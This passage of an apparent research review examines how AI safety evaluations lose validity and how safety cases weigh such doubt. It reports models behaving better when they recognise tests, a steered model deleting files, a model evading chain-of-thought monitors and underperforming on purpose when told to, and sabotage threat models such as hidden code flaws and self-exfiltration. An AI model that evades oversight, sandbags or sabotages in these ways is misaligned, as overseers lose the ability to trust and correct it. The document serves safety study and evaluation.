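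But in over 80% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 also remarked that the situation looked like a test. Given this *evaluation awareness*, the zero may mean that training made the model behave better everywhere, or only where it suspects a test. Apollo Research, an outside group that also tested the model, could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025).

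Anthropic's researchers tried to separate the explanations by suppressing the awareness inside the network, in an experiment that Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme later cited. They chose 14 directions in the activations that might represent it. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The researchers derived the remaining directions from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They tested one direction *v* at a time, replacing the activation *h* at every token with

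*h*′ = *h* − *c v*,

where *c* sets the strength.

Subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Misaligned actions rose from zero to as much as 8–9% with some directions, but most gave 1–5% or none. Because any strong disturbance might damage the model's good behaviour, the researchers also subtracted ten random SAE features of the same size. These reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions. A classifier removed garbled answers from all the results.

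The experiment supports the claim that Sonnet 4.5's score of zero depended partly on representations related to testing or fiction, but the 8% figure doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves when nobody is testing it. That figure is the highest of 14 attempts, at strengths the researchers tuned to make the effects visible, so it overstates what a typical direction did. It could also be too low for a model with no awareness of being tested, because subtracting one direction may leave other representations of the test in place. And real users rarely set up situations like these.

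Even that claim is not the only possible explanation. Subtraction may have impaired the model's reasoning. In one transcript, the altered model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing it, which is unusual even for misbehaving models. A direction might also represent both awareness and something ethical, so subtracting it would remove both. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct, but it can't rule it out. The random features are a weak control for this possibility, since few of them would have had any ethical content to remove.

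The effect also varied between tests:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misaligned actions | After subtraction | Sonnet 4, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not stated |

The sabotage results are the best evidence that Sonnet 4.5 really improved, because even with its awareness of being tested suppressed, it misbehaved far less than Sonnet 4. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 sometimes misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots when its awareness was suppressed. Anthropic concludes that later training improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests, though recognition probably also contributed to its scores.

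Subtraction is artificial, so the researchers also looked for the relation in 1,000 unaltered answers from the earlier snapshot. Among answers that did not mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted which were misaligned, but only slightly better than chance.

Counting the model's remarks about tests probably misses some of its awareness. To look for more, the researchers exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. If *s* is the list of scores that a model gives to each possible next token, they sampled from

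*s*(4.5) + α[*s*(4.5) − *s*(4)].

Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary Sonnet 4.5. At α = 1, the model described more scenarios as tests and often did so earlier, including in a case where the ordinary model had said nothing about being tested. The model need not be scheming, since, as Anthropic points out, recognising a test might simply remind it of its principles. This makes little difference to the test's validity, because the model may not get that reminder in real work.

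Later models have made the problem harder to ignore. Anthropic withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on a test suite about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. It explained, in a passage quoted by the blogger Willison, that the model often recognised all three scenarios, and probably did so even when it didn't mention it. Anthropic included the suppression experiment in a later system card. The Claude Sonnet 5 card reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier ones did, and that its internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have been modest so far. Anthropic proposes building more realistic tests, because even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived ones would not be enough.

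### When written reasoning reveals less

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. A second model can read this text and alert someone if it finds, for example, a plan to cheat. This monitor works only while the reasoning behind an action appears in the text. Developers mostly train models to get good results, so readable reasoning is a by-product that a change in training could remove.

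Korbak and colleagues raised this concern in a 2025 position paper. According to Gizmodo, its co-authors included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and it called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents. Early measurements were encouraging. According to Winsome Marketing, an OpenAI study with 13 evaluations found that leading models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and longer reasoning generally helped.

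By September 2026, the signal from chain-of-thought monitoring had weakened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as calling this "a substantial decrease". Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded, including when it deliberately underperformed in a test. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

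Evading a monitor when told to is different from doing so unprompted, and OpenAI judges Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour. But Astra is also harder to monitor, which makes this number harder to interpret. Leaving false alarms aside, the number of flags is the number of times a model misbehaves multiplied by the share the monitor catches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80. If Astra received 40 flags, it might have misbehaved 50 times if the monitor still caught 80%, or 100 times if it caught only 40%. A monitor that also sees actions should be less affected than one that relies on the reasoning. Even so, anyone who cites the flags as evidence of better behaviour needs to know the detection rate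 for both models.

OpenAI treats alignment as the primary protection and monitoring as an additional layer. Demoting monitoring is sensible because an alarm from a weaker monitor is still useful, but the absence of one is much less reassuring. If a monitor with negligible false alarms catches 90% of misbehaviour, the absence of an alarm cuts the odds that the model misbehaved by a factor of ten. If it catches 50%, the odds only halve. OpenAI also concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

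Nobody has established why monitorability fell. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation before the model writes anything. The safety experts Fortune (2026) interviewed feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until the reasoning was completely opaque, but they did not claim that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* discusses a successor that OpenAI had released by late November, so the September measurements already describe an older model.

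### When the test runs out of range

Capability tests matter for safety too, since a developer may argue that a model is safe partly because it can't do something dangerous. A test with too few hard problems undermines that argument because it can't show how much more capable a stronger model is than the last one.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures *time horizons*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the length of task that it should complete half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a human expert. METR runs the model on many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a logistic curve to the results. Such a curve can take the form

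P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To locate *h* well, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, including many that the model fails.

Those tasks ran out in 2026. The suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, as METR (2026) acknowledged in March. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice as long as any task in the suite, so it depends on extending the curve beyond the data. Other reasonable curve shapes lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

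In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It kept its estimates for weaker models, which the suite can still measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One new task was to design evaluations for METR, whose staff found none of the models' designs useful. The longer tasks extend the old scale, and tasks that require judgement measure something the old suite largely left out.

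### When the test itself is faulty

SWE-bench Verified had a different fault, present from the start. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems to remove unfair ones. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

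OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned.
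- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The auditors chose problems that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If those were impossible and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, and the best models were already at 80.9%. These faults hardly affected comparisons between models when models failed most of the problems, but they became important once models could solve nearly everything else.

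The second reason was *contamination*, meaning models had seen test material during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

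Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the errors don't simply cancel out, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a faulty test that a better programmer would fail. Near the ceiling, a higher score may therefore mean only that a model saw more of the answers. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

### What should trigger a new check

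In these cases, the tests' ordinary results contained the warning signs. Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested, and improvement in SWE-bench scores slowed. METR (2026) reported in January, more than three months before its notice, that error bars were widening as models approached the limits of its tasks. Developers can therefore decide in advance which events will require them to revalidate a test.

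| Trigger | What may have changed | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New training method or architecture | The signal that a monitor or probe reads | The detection rate on known misbehaviour |
| Jump in capability | Whether the model can recognise the test or exploit its scoring | Signs of awareness, and a sample of passes read by hand |
| Score near 0% or 100% | Whether the test can still tell models apart | Harder cases, faulty items and models with known flaws |
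| Disagreement between instruments | Whether each still measures what people use it for | Both instruments on the same models |

A perfect safety score can also be a sign that a test has stopped working. A model that misbehaves in 3% of situations like the honeypots would still get through 100 independent ones without a misaligned action about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A developer can learn more by running the test on a model organism with a known flaw. If that model also takes no misaligned actions, the test no longer detects that flaw.

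Disagreements between measures are harder to interpret. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's measurements and the forecasts based on them greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. His evidence is data from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. In OpenAI's data, the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. But METR's original tasks are self-contained and scored automatically, and METR warns that models do worse on messier work. Its figures can be accurate for those tasks and still be a poor guide to a company's research. The disagreement is therefore a good reason not to substitute one measure for the other in a safety argument.

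### Why old and new tests should overlap

A developer replacing a test should first run the old and new versions on the same models. Otherwise, if the last model on the old test scores 10% and the first on the new test scores 20%, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the models. The newsletter Understanding AI similarly says that there is no obvious way to compare scores from different benchmarks.

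METR's change of task suite in January 2026 shows how large the effect can be. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, then remeasured many of the same models. The time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The ratio of GPT-5's measured horizon to GPT-4's therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the GPT-4 version, although none of the models had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. If METR had not remeasured the same models, someone could have mistaken these changes for a sudden acceleration in AI. METR attributes them mainly to the new tasks and random noise.

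Developers have to start running the old and new tests on the same models while the old test still works. If all those models score close to 100% on the old test, their results can't show how the two scales correspond. Recent models all score close to zero on honeypots, so developers would need to include older models that sometimes misbehaved, or model organisms with flaws of different strengths. They would also need to check whether each model recognised the old and new scenarios as tests equally often, since a new test that finds more misbehaviour may be better at detecting bad intentions or just more convincing.

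After the overlap, a developer can keep the old test for a narrower purpose. If a model recognises a honeypot, passing it shows little about how the model behaves elsewhere, but deleting the files anyway is still a reason to investigate before release.

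## How far may a safety decision rest on a model that may be wrong?

Developers have to decide whether to release an AI system while some of their tests are losing accuracy and nobody can confirm their explanations of its behaviour. Companies in industries such as nuclear power and aviation handle a similar problem by writing a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Readers of a safety case can see where its conclusion depends on a doubtful model and work out what would follow if that model were wrong, though the uncertainty remains.

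### Claims, evidence and defeaters

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard notation with three parts. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings, and evidence is data that supports a claim. An argument connects evidence to a claim, or narrower claims to a broader one. Many arguments also need a side-claim, an assumption without which the conclusion doesn't follow.

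In one example, a company claims that it can detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Three narrower claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more, and the company shuts the system down within one more. The days add up to seven, but the conclusion also depends on the side-claim that each step begins as soon as the last one ends.

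*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) gives a fuller example. It describes a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. Its safeguards include refusal training, filters on requests and answers, and account bans. The developer's main claim is that the assistant, with these safeguards, doesn't raise the risk above a threshold *T*. To support this claim, the developer has to show that only one route to harm matters, that the safeguards keep the risk from that route below *T*, and that the safeguards will stay in place. The table lists some of the lower-level claims, with possible defeaters that aren't part of the published case.

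| Claim | Evidence in the published case | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The test requests represent what real users would ask | Expert assessment | Users find an easier route to the same harm |
| The testers are better at evading safeguards than novices are | The developer hires them for their skill and pays them for success | The public finds a trick that the testers missed |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Models don't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough | The model recognises the tests |
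| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | A written policy | Managers delay because the product is profitable |

Defeaters are reasons to doubt different parts of a safety case. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a novice getting past the safeguards in an afternoon. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence. For instance, testers who own shares in the company may not look very hard for faults. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. For example, a model that behaves well in a test it recognises may not behave well elsewhere.

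Each kind of problem needs a different response. If a novice succeeded, the developer has to improve the safeguards. If the testers were badly motivated, the developer can hire others and repeat the test. But repeating a test that the model recognises won't help, because it would still be unclear what the results mean.

### A toy model inside the argument

The testers' results show how long it takes to evade the safeguards, but not whether that is long enough to deter people. Clymer and colleagues use an *uplift model* to estimate this. It compares the risk with the safeguarded assistant to the risk if the assistant didn't exist. In each situation, the yearly risk is

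*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the expected number of attempts to cause the harm, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The uplift is the difference between the two risks.

The model treats safeguards as a delay. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a novice needs answers to 300 requests and makes ten a day, which takes 30 days without safeguards. If the testers' results imply that evading the safeguards would add 60 days, the novice needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success. The safeguards then prevent harm to the extent that people give up between day 30 and day 90.

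Only part of the risk estimate comes from testing. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and how persistent people are. The model also makes six assumptions, "some of which are false". Clymer and colleagues say a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. One assumption is that attempts are independent, which would be false if attackers shared their methods. Another is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.

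Uplift is hard to estimate conservatively because it is the difference between the risk with the assistant and the risk without it. A cautious expert might assume that novices are quite likely to succeed without AI, which raises the estimate of the existing risk but lowers the estimate of what the assistant adds.

The model can also simulate a sudden failure, in which someone publishes a method that defeats all the safeguards. With the example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who responded within one month would be in time. That result depends on the harm taking a long time to prepare. If a novice could cause it within a few days of getting past the safeguards, responding within a month would be much too slow.

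Clymer and colleagues call this "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and think it is generally more helpful than no model. That seems right for some purposes, such as comparing two safeguards or finding out which estimate affects the result most. Showing that the risk is below *T* is more demanding, because the answer should stay the same across all plausible settings. If one plausible estimate of people's persistence puts the risk above *T*, the decision depends on that estimate, and whoever makes it needs to know that.

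### Finding and ranking the doubts

*Assurance 2.0*, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, sets out how to build confidence in a safety case. The team making the case first writes the argument for safety, then looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and finally decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. Barrett and colleagues applied the framework to an existing template for a safety case about cyber misuse.

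They expect developers to be biased, since people who write a safety case for their own product want it to succeed. Their remedy is to have other people attack it. Team members first imagine that the case has failed and ask for the most likely reason. Colleagues who didn't work on the case, and then outside reviewers, look for further defeaters. Outside reviewers of one missile defence system discovered a risk of accidental launch. A person involved thought this was partly because the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. But outside reviewers can't correct an assumption they share with the developer, so it matters whether they rely on the same tests.

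Until the team resolves a defeater, the claim it casts doubt on and every claim that depends on that claim count as unsupported. The team can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or assess the risk and accept what remains as a residual doubt.

Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with defeaters that attack the reasoning, then those that would force wide changes to the system or the argument. The rest get a score:

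priority = (*w*₁ × probability + *w*₂ × impact) / (*w*₃ × effort).

Probability is the chance that the defeater is right, impact is how much confidence in the main claim would rise if the team refuted the defeater, and the *w*s are weights. In the seven-day example, one defeater is that new attacks have gone undetected for weeks. With hypothetical values of 0.75 for probability, 0.08 for impact and 0.6 for effort, and all weights equal to 1, it scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38. The other defeater, that managers under pressure may not follow the shutdown procedure, scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the team should investigate the undetected attacks first.

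The formula adds probability to impact, which can produce odd rankings. If two defeaters need equal effort, one with a probability of 0.9 and an impact of only 0.01 ranks above one with a probability of 0.3 and an impact of 0.4. Barrett and colleagues note that the impacts in their example are about ten times smaller than the probabilities, and they advise teams to check how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. A simple alternative would be to multiply probability by impact.

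### Why a single probability is hard to defend

An executive might prefer a single probability for the whole case, and Barrett and colleagues calculated one for the seven-day claim. That claim depends on seven judgements: three about how well the evidence supports each narrower claim, three about the side-claims for those narrower claims, and one about the side-claim that joins them. They gave these judgements hypothetical probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9. If the judgements are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives a chance of about 0.17 that all seven hold.

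A more cautious method adds up the doubts. If *p*₁ to *p*₇ are the seven probabilities, then

confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + … + (1 − *p*₇)].

In this example the doubts add up to 1.5, so the method guarantees nothing. To reach 95% confidence by either method, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven judgements. For a case with 70 judgements, it would need more than 99.9% in each.

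Such precision is unrealistic for a question like whether executives would really shut down a profitable system. The product also depends on the three steps being independent, which is doubtful because the same staff and budget may affect all of them. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the lower bound holds without it. Spelling out more claims can also lower the result, because each one adds some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to correct for this by hand, which makes the number more subjective. A route to harm that nobody thought of doesn't appear in the diagram, so it doesn't reduce the number.

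Barrett and colleagues tried to make the judgements more repeatable by asking 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play experts such as economists and policy analysts. The copies revised their estimates after seeing one another's answers. For the defeater that developers have incentives not to shut systems down, their average estimate was 67%, and repeated runs differed by only a few percentage points. But copies of one model probably share errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

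Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that these numbers are useful for comparing versions of an argument, but not as a trusted measure of confidence in the whole argument. They cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

### An audit with a blind spot

A smaller calculation can still show how much depends on a method's validity. In this invented example, a model has a 5% chance of having a serious flaw. An audit catches 80% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. If *m* is the chance that the audit misses a flaw that is there, the chance of a flaw after a clean result is

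0.05*m* / (0.05*m* + 0.95).

If the audit misses a flaw with probability *m* = 0.2, a clean result leaves a 1.0% chance of a flaw. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that the audit cannot detect this kind of flaw at all. Then *m* = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the chance of a flaw after a clean result more than doubles, to 2.3%.

A second clean audit helps, but how much depends on why the audits fail.

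| Audits, all clean | Chance of missing a flaw | Chance of a flaw afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One, with no blind spot | 0.20 | 1.0% |
| One, with a 30% chance of a blind spot | 0.44 | 2.3% |
| Two, whose failures are independent | 0.44² = 0.19 | 1.0% |
| Two, with the same possible blind spot | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.33 | 1.7% |

If the audits share the blind spot, repeated clean results can never bring the risk below about 1.6%. A model that detects when people are testing it could cause such a shared failure.

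A common cause of failure makes the second audit less valuable, because only one of the audits has to work. In the seven-day claim, by contrast, all the judgements had to be right, so a common cause that made them right or wrong together could make the whole claim more likely than the product of their separate probabilities.

A developer could estimate the 80% by running the audit on model organisms with planted flaws. The 30% is the chance that the real flaw differs from the planted ones in a way that hides it from the audit, and estimating it remains a matter of judgement. Most of the final confidence came from the 95% chance that the model was sound before the audit, which one clean result raises only to 99% on the most favourable reading. Assurance 2.0 therefore asks assessors to consider how much a piece of evidence changed their confidence, as well as how confident they ended up.

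### How much weight interpretability can carry

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) mentions that Sharkey and colleagues have discussed how understanding a model's internals might inform a safety case. The paper treats this kind of qualitative reasoning as familiar to safety engineers. That familiarity does not settle how much of a safety case should depend on such reasoning.

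The most cautious answer is to use interpretability only as supporting evidence, so that the developer's safety case would be sufficient without it. This makes sense as long as different circuits can pass the same tests and scores on model organisms depend on how researchers made the organisms. But it limits interpretability to cases that other evidence has already settled. If a model can pass behavioural tests by recognising that it is being tested, there may be no other evidence that addresses the problem.

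Another option is to use interpretability to check behavioural tests. Even an imperfect method can justify doubt about a test before it is reliable enough to justify trust in one. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, misbehaviour returned, which gave reason to doubt the model's perfect score. If no misbehaviour had returned, the result would have been less informative, because the researchers might have suppressed the wrong directions.

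In the example of the invented audits, replacing the second audit with a method that is no more accurate but has a separate blind spot reduces the remaining risk from 1.7% to 1.0%. The developer would have to show that the blind spots are separate, perhaps by building a model organism that passes the behavioural test and checking whether the interpretability method exposes it.

A third possibility is to require interpretability evidence before anyone can release a sufficiently capable future model. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to argue first that a system can't cause harm, then that controls prevent it from doing so, and later that it is trustworthy. Trustworthiness is hard to establish from behaviour alone if the system can detect when it is being observed.

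However, if a regulator required this evidence today, companies could meet the requirement with probe scores and lists of SAE features whose validity nobody had established. The regulator could instead set a standard that a method must meet, such as a detection rate on flaws planted by independent teams. If capable systems arrive before any method meets that standard, anyone who considers internal evidence necessary has to say that developers should wait, because letting them go ahead with strong controls would mean treating interpretability as desirable but not required.

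Checking behavioural tests is currently the easiest use of interpretability to justify, because it can change a decision without a complete or certain explanation of the model.

### What stakes and reversibility change

The same remaining risk can be acceptable for one decision and not for another. Barrett and colleagues point out that standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much assurance a given level of risk requires. No such standard exists for the most advanced AI systems, so developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance to require.

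A simple rule, which leaves out much that matters, is to release a model only if the expected loss is smaller than the benefit. If a flaw would cause a loss 50 times the benefit, the break-even risk is 1 in 50, or 2%. In the invented example, the risk of a flaw after one clean audit is 1.0% if people take the audit's accuracy at face value, which justifies release, but 2.3% if they allow for the blind spot, which doesn't. If the loss would be 80 times the benefit, the break-even risk is 1.25%, and two clean audits justify release if they fail independently but not if they share a blind spot.

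If the loss would be 1,000 times the benefit, the break-even risk is 0.1%, and none of these results brings the risk close to that level. If the loss would be only ten times the benefit, the developer could release the model without an audit, because the original 5% risk is already below the break-even risk of 10%. More certainty about a method's validity is therefore most useful when a plausible error about that validity would change the decision.

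Being able to withdraw a system can reduce the loss from a flaw. Suppose the loss would be 500 times the benefit, so that the break-even risk is 0.2%. If the developer could withdraw the system in time to prevent 90% of the damage, the loss would fall to 50 times the benefit and the break-even risk would rise to 2%. But this depends on monitoring to detect the trouble. If the monitoring misses the same flaw as the audit, nobody will know to withdraw the system. Some consequences also outlast a withdrawal. For example, after a company shuts down a coding agent, its products still run the code the agent wrote.

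The rule fails for extreme harms. Feakins and colleagues note that if a system had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem to be infinite. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means stopping when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This gives developers a reason to keep improving a system that already meets its target. But if the harm counted as infinite, no cost would be disproportionate, so applying the principle still requires a finite estimate of the harm or a separate limit on the risk.

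### Keeping the case up to date

A developer who plans to reverse a decision if necessary has to keep checking the argument for it. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. In their view, too many rely on the developers having tested the finished product and found no problem. Aircraft are safe, they write, because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and test flights are only one step in the argument.

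They want the safety case to begin with development and continue until the developer retires the system. Engineers should first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and record what remains. For example, a developer that can't remove all the information relevant to weapons from its training data can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add further safeguards. A named person then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Without this process, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that people write to approve a decision they have already made.

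The criticism is only partly fair to the misuse case of Clymer and colleagues. In their case, the developer keeps testing after release, searches the internet and black markets for new ways around the safeguards, and has to act before the estimated risk crosses the threshold. But the case begins with a model that already has dangerous abilities, and Clymer and colleagues say little about whether different training data could have prevented those abilities.

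The comparison with aircraft is also limited because developers often can't predict what a change in training will do, whereas an engineer can calculate the effect of strengthening a wing. Researchers found, for example, that training models on insecure code made them misbehave in unrelated conversations. Records of careful development are therefore weaker evidence for an AI system than for an aircraft, and the safety argument has to rely more on tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not transfer. They sketch a safety case about deception and weapons to illustrate their approach, but they haven't tested whether the approach leads to safer systems.

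### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A sound safety case is of limited use if the person who approves the release doesn't understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues think this danger is growing, because companies are under pressure to decide quickly and AI can produce coherent documents that no person has thought through (*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, 2026). In August 2026 they reported a trial of a method for making a decision-maker's understanding explicit and testable.

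The method adds two documents to a safety case. In the first, the *Understanding Basis*, experts explain why the available understanding is sufficient for the decision. They list the simplifications in the argument and justify each one as "true enough". The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such simplifications *felicitous falsehoods*, meaning inaccuracies that help people understand something. Sturtevant's additive rule would qualify if the purpose were to put genes in order.

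The decision-maker writes the second document, the *Personal Understanding Statement*. It covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. The decision-maker should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and say how it might need revising. In one proposed test, the decision-maker has to find the flaw in a plausible argument written by an AI.

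Decision-makers list what they don't understand and note whether the decision depends on it. Someone can reasonably use an evaluation's result without knowing how the evaluation works, as long as they can say why they trust the people who do.

The trial concerned RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work beside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wanted a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The danger under study was that the agent might secretly pursue its own goals. For 12 weeks, a team of four played the experts and the decision-maker.

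The team began with Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm in this way. That argument covered use inside Google and relied on Google's oversight. Its reviewers took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion in damage, while RobotCorp's limits were $10 million or a single death. The team also examined four simplifications in the argument, including the assumption that hiding from oversight is much the same for an AI as for a person. None was true enough for RobotCorp, so the team treated three as defeaters and replaced the fourth.

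The team therefore redesigned the system, adding physical limits that the robots' software couldn't override and several independent checks on the agent's code. Any change to the model, its supporting software or its permissions would suspend the agent's right to add code until the company had tested it again. The team now claimed that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months was below 1 in 10,000.

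Like the repeated audits, the checks behind this claim provide much less protection if they fail for the same reason. The team recorded that the checking tools might all miss the same faults, especially if the coding agent had helped to write them. It also had no evidence yet that the new controls worked, and it had not derived the figure of 1 in 10,000. So the team changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for developing the controls and gathering the evidence. The argument was inadequate for deployment but could still help with this cheaper and less dangerous choice.

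Barrett and colleagues' new safety case shows a risk of using weak evidence as support. They kept Google DeepMind's argument in it to add confidence, although they considered the argument flawed. They acknowledge that this is somewhat incoherent and expect to remove the argument from a later version.

The trial shows that people can apply the method, but not that it improves decisions. The company was imaginary, nobody compared the method with an ordinary safety case, and the team had help from the researcher who developed the method. Team members did discover gaps in their own understanding when they wrote their statements. They also devised tests of understanding, but nobody took them. The study also leaves open what would justify long chains of trust, in which a chief executive relies on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

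Researchers could run a stronger trial by planting a serious flaw in a safety case, much as they do with model organisms. They could then give the case to real decision-makers and see whether those who pass the tests of understanding are more likely to find the flaw.

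## What changed when one developer revised its risk argument?

Anthropic has published its argument that its Claude models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. It released a pilot version in October 2025 and revised it in February, April and August 2026, while the models became much more capable. Every version states its claims and gives a rating, so readers can see how a safety model is revised as the system it describes changes.

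The argument concerns what Anthropic first called *sabotage*. The company uses its models heavily for coding and research, so a model with dangerous goals could distort the results of safety research, leave a hidden flaw in code for a later model to exploit, or run copies of itself outside the company's control.

### Four versions of the argument

In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that it is called a risk report rather than a safety case because it describes the existing risk and does not argue that the risk is below a preset level.

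Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research at which the company's policy required an argument of this kind. But using capability tests to rule that out had come to depend on more subjective assessments than the company liked, so it published the February version, the *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model, anyway. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also dated February, set the same four claims beside assessments of automated research and of chemical and biological weapons. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview, which only a small group of customers could use.

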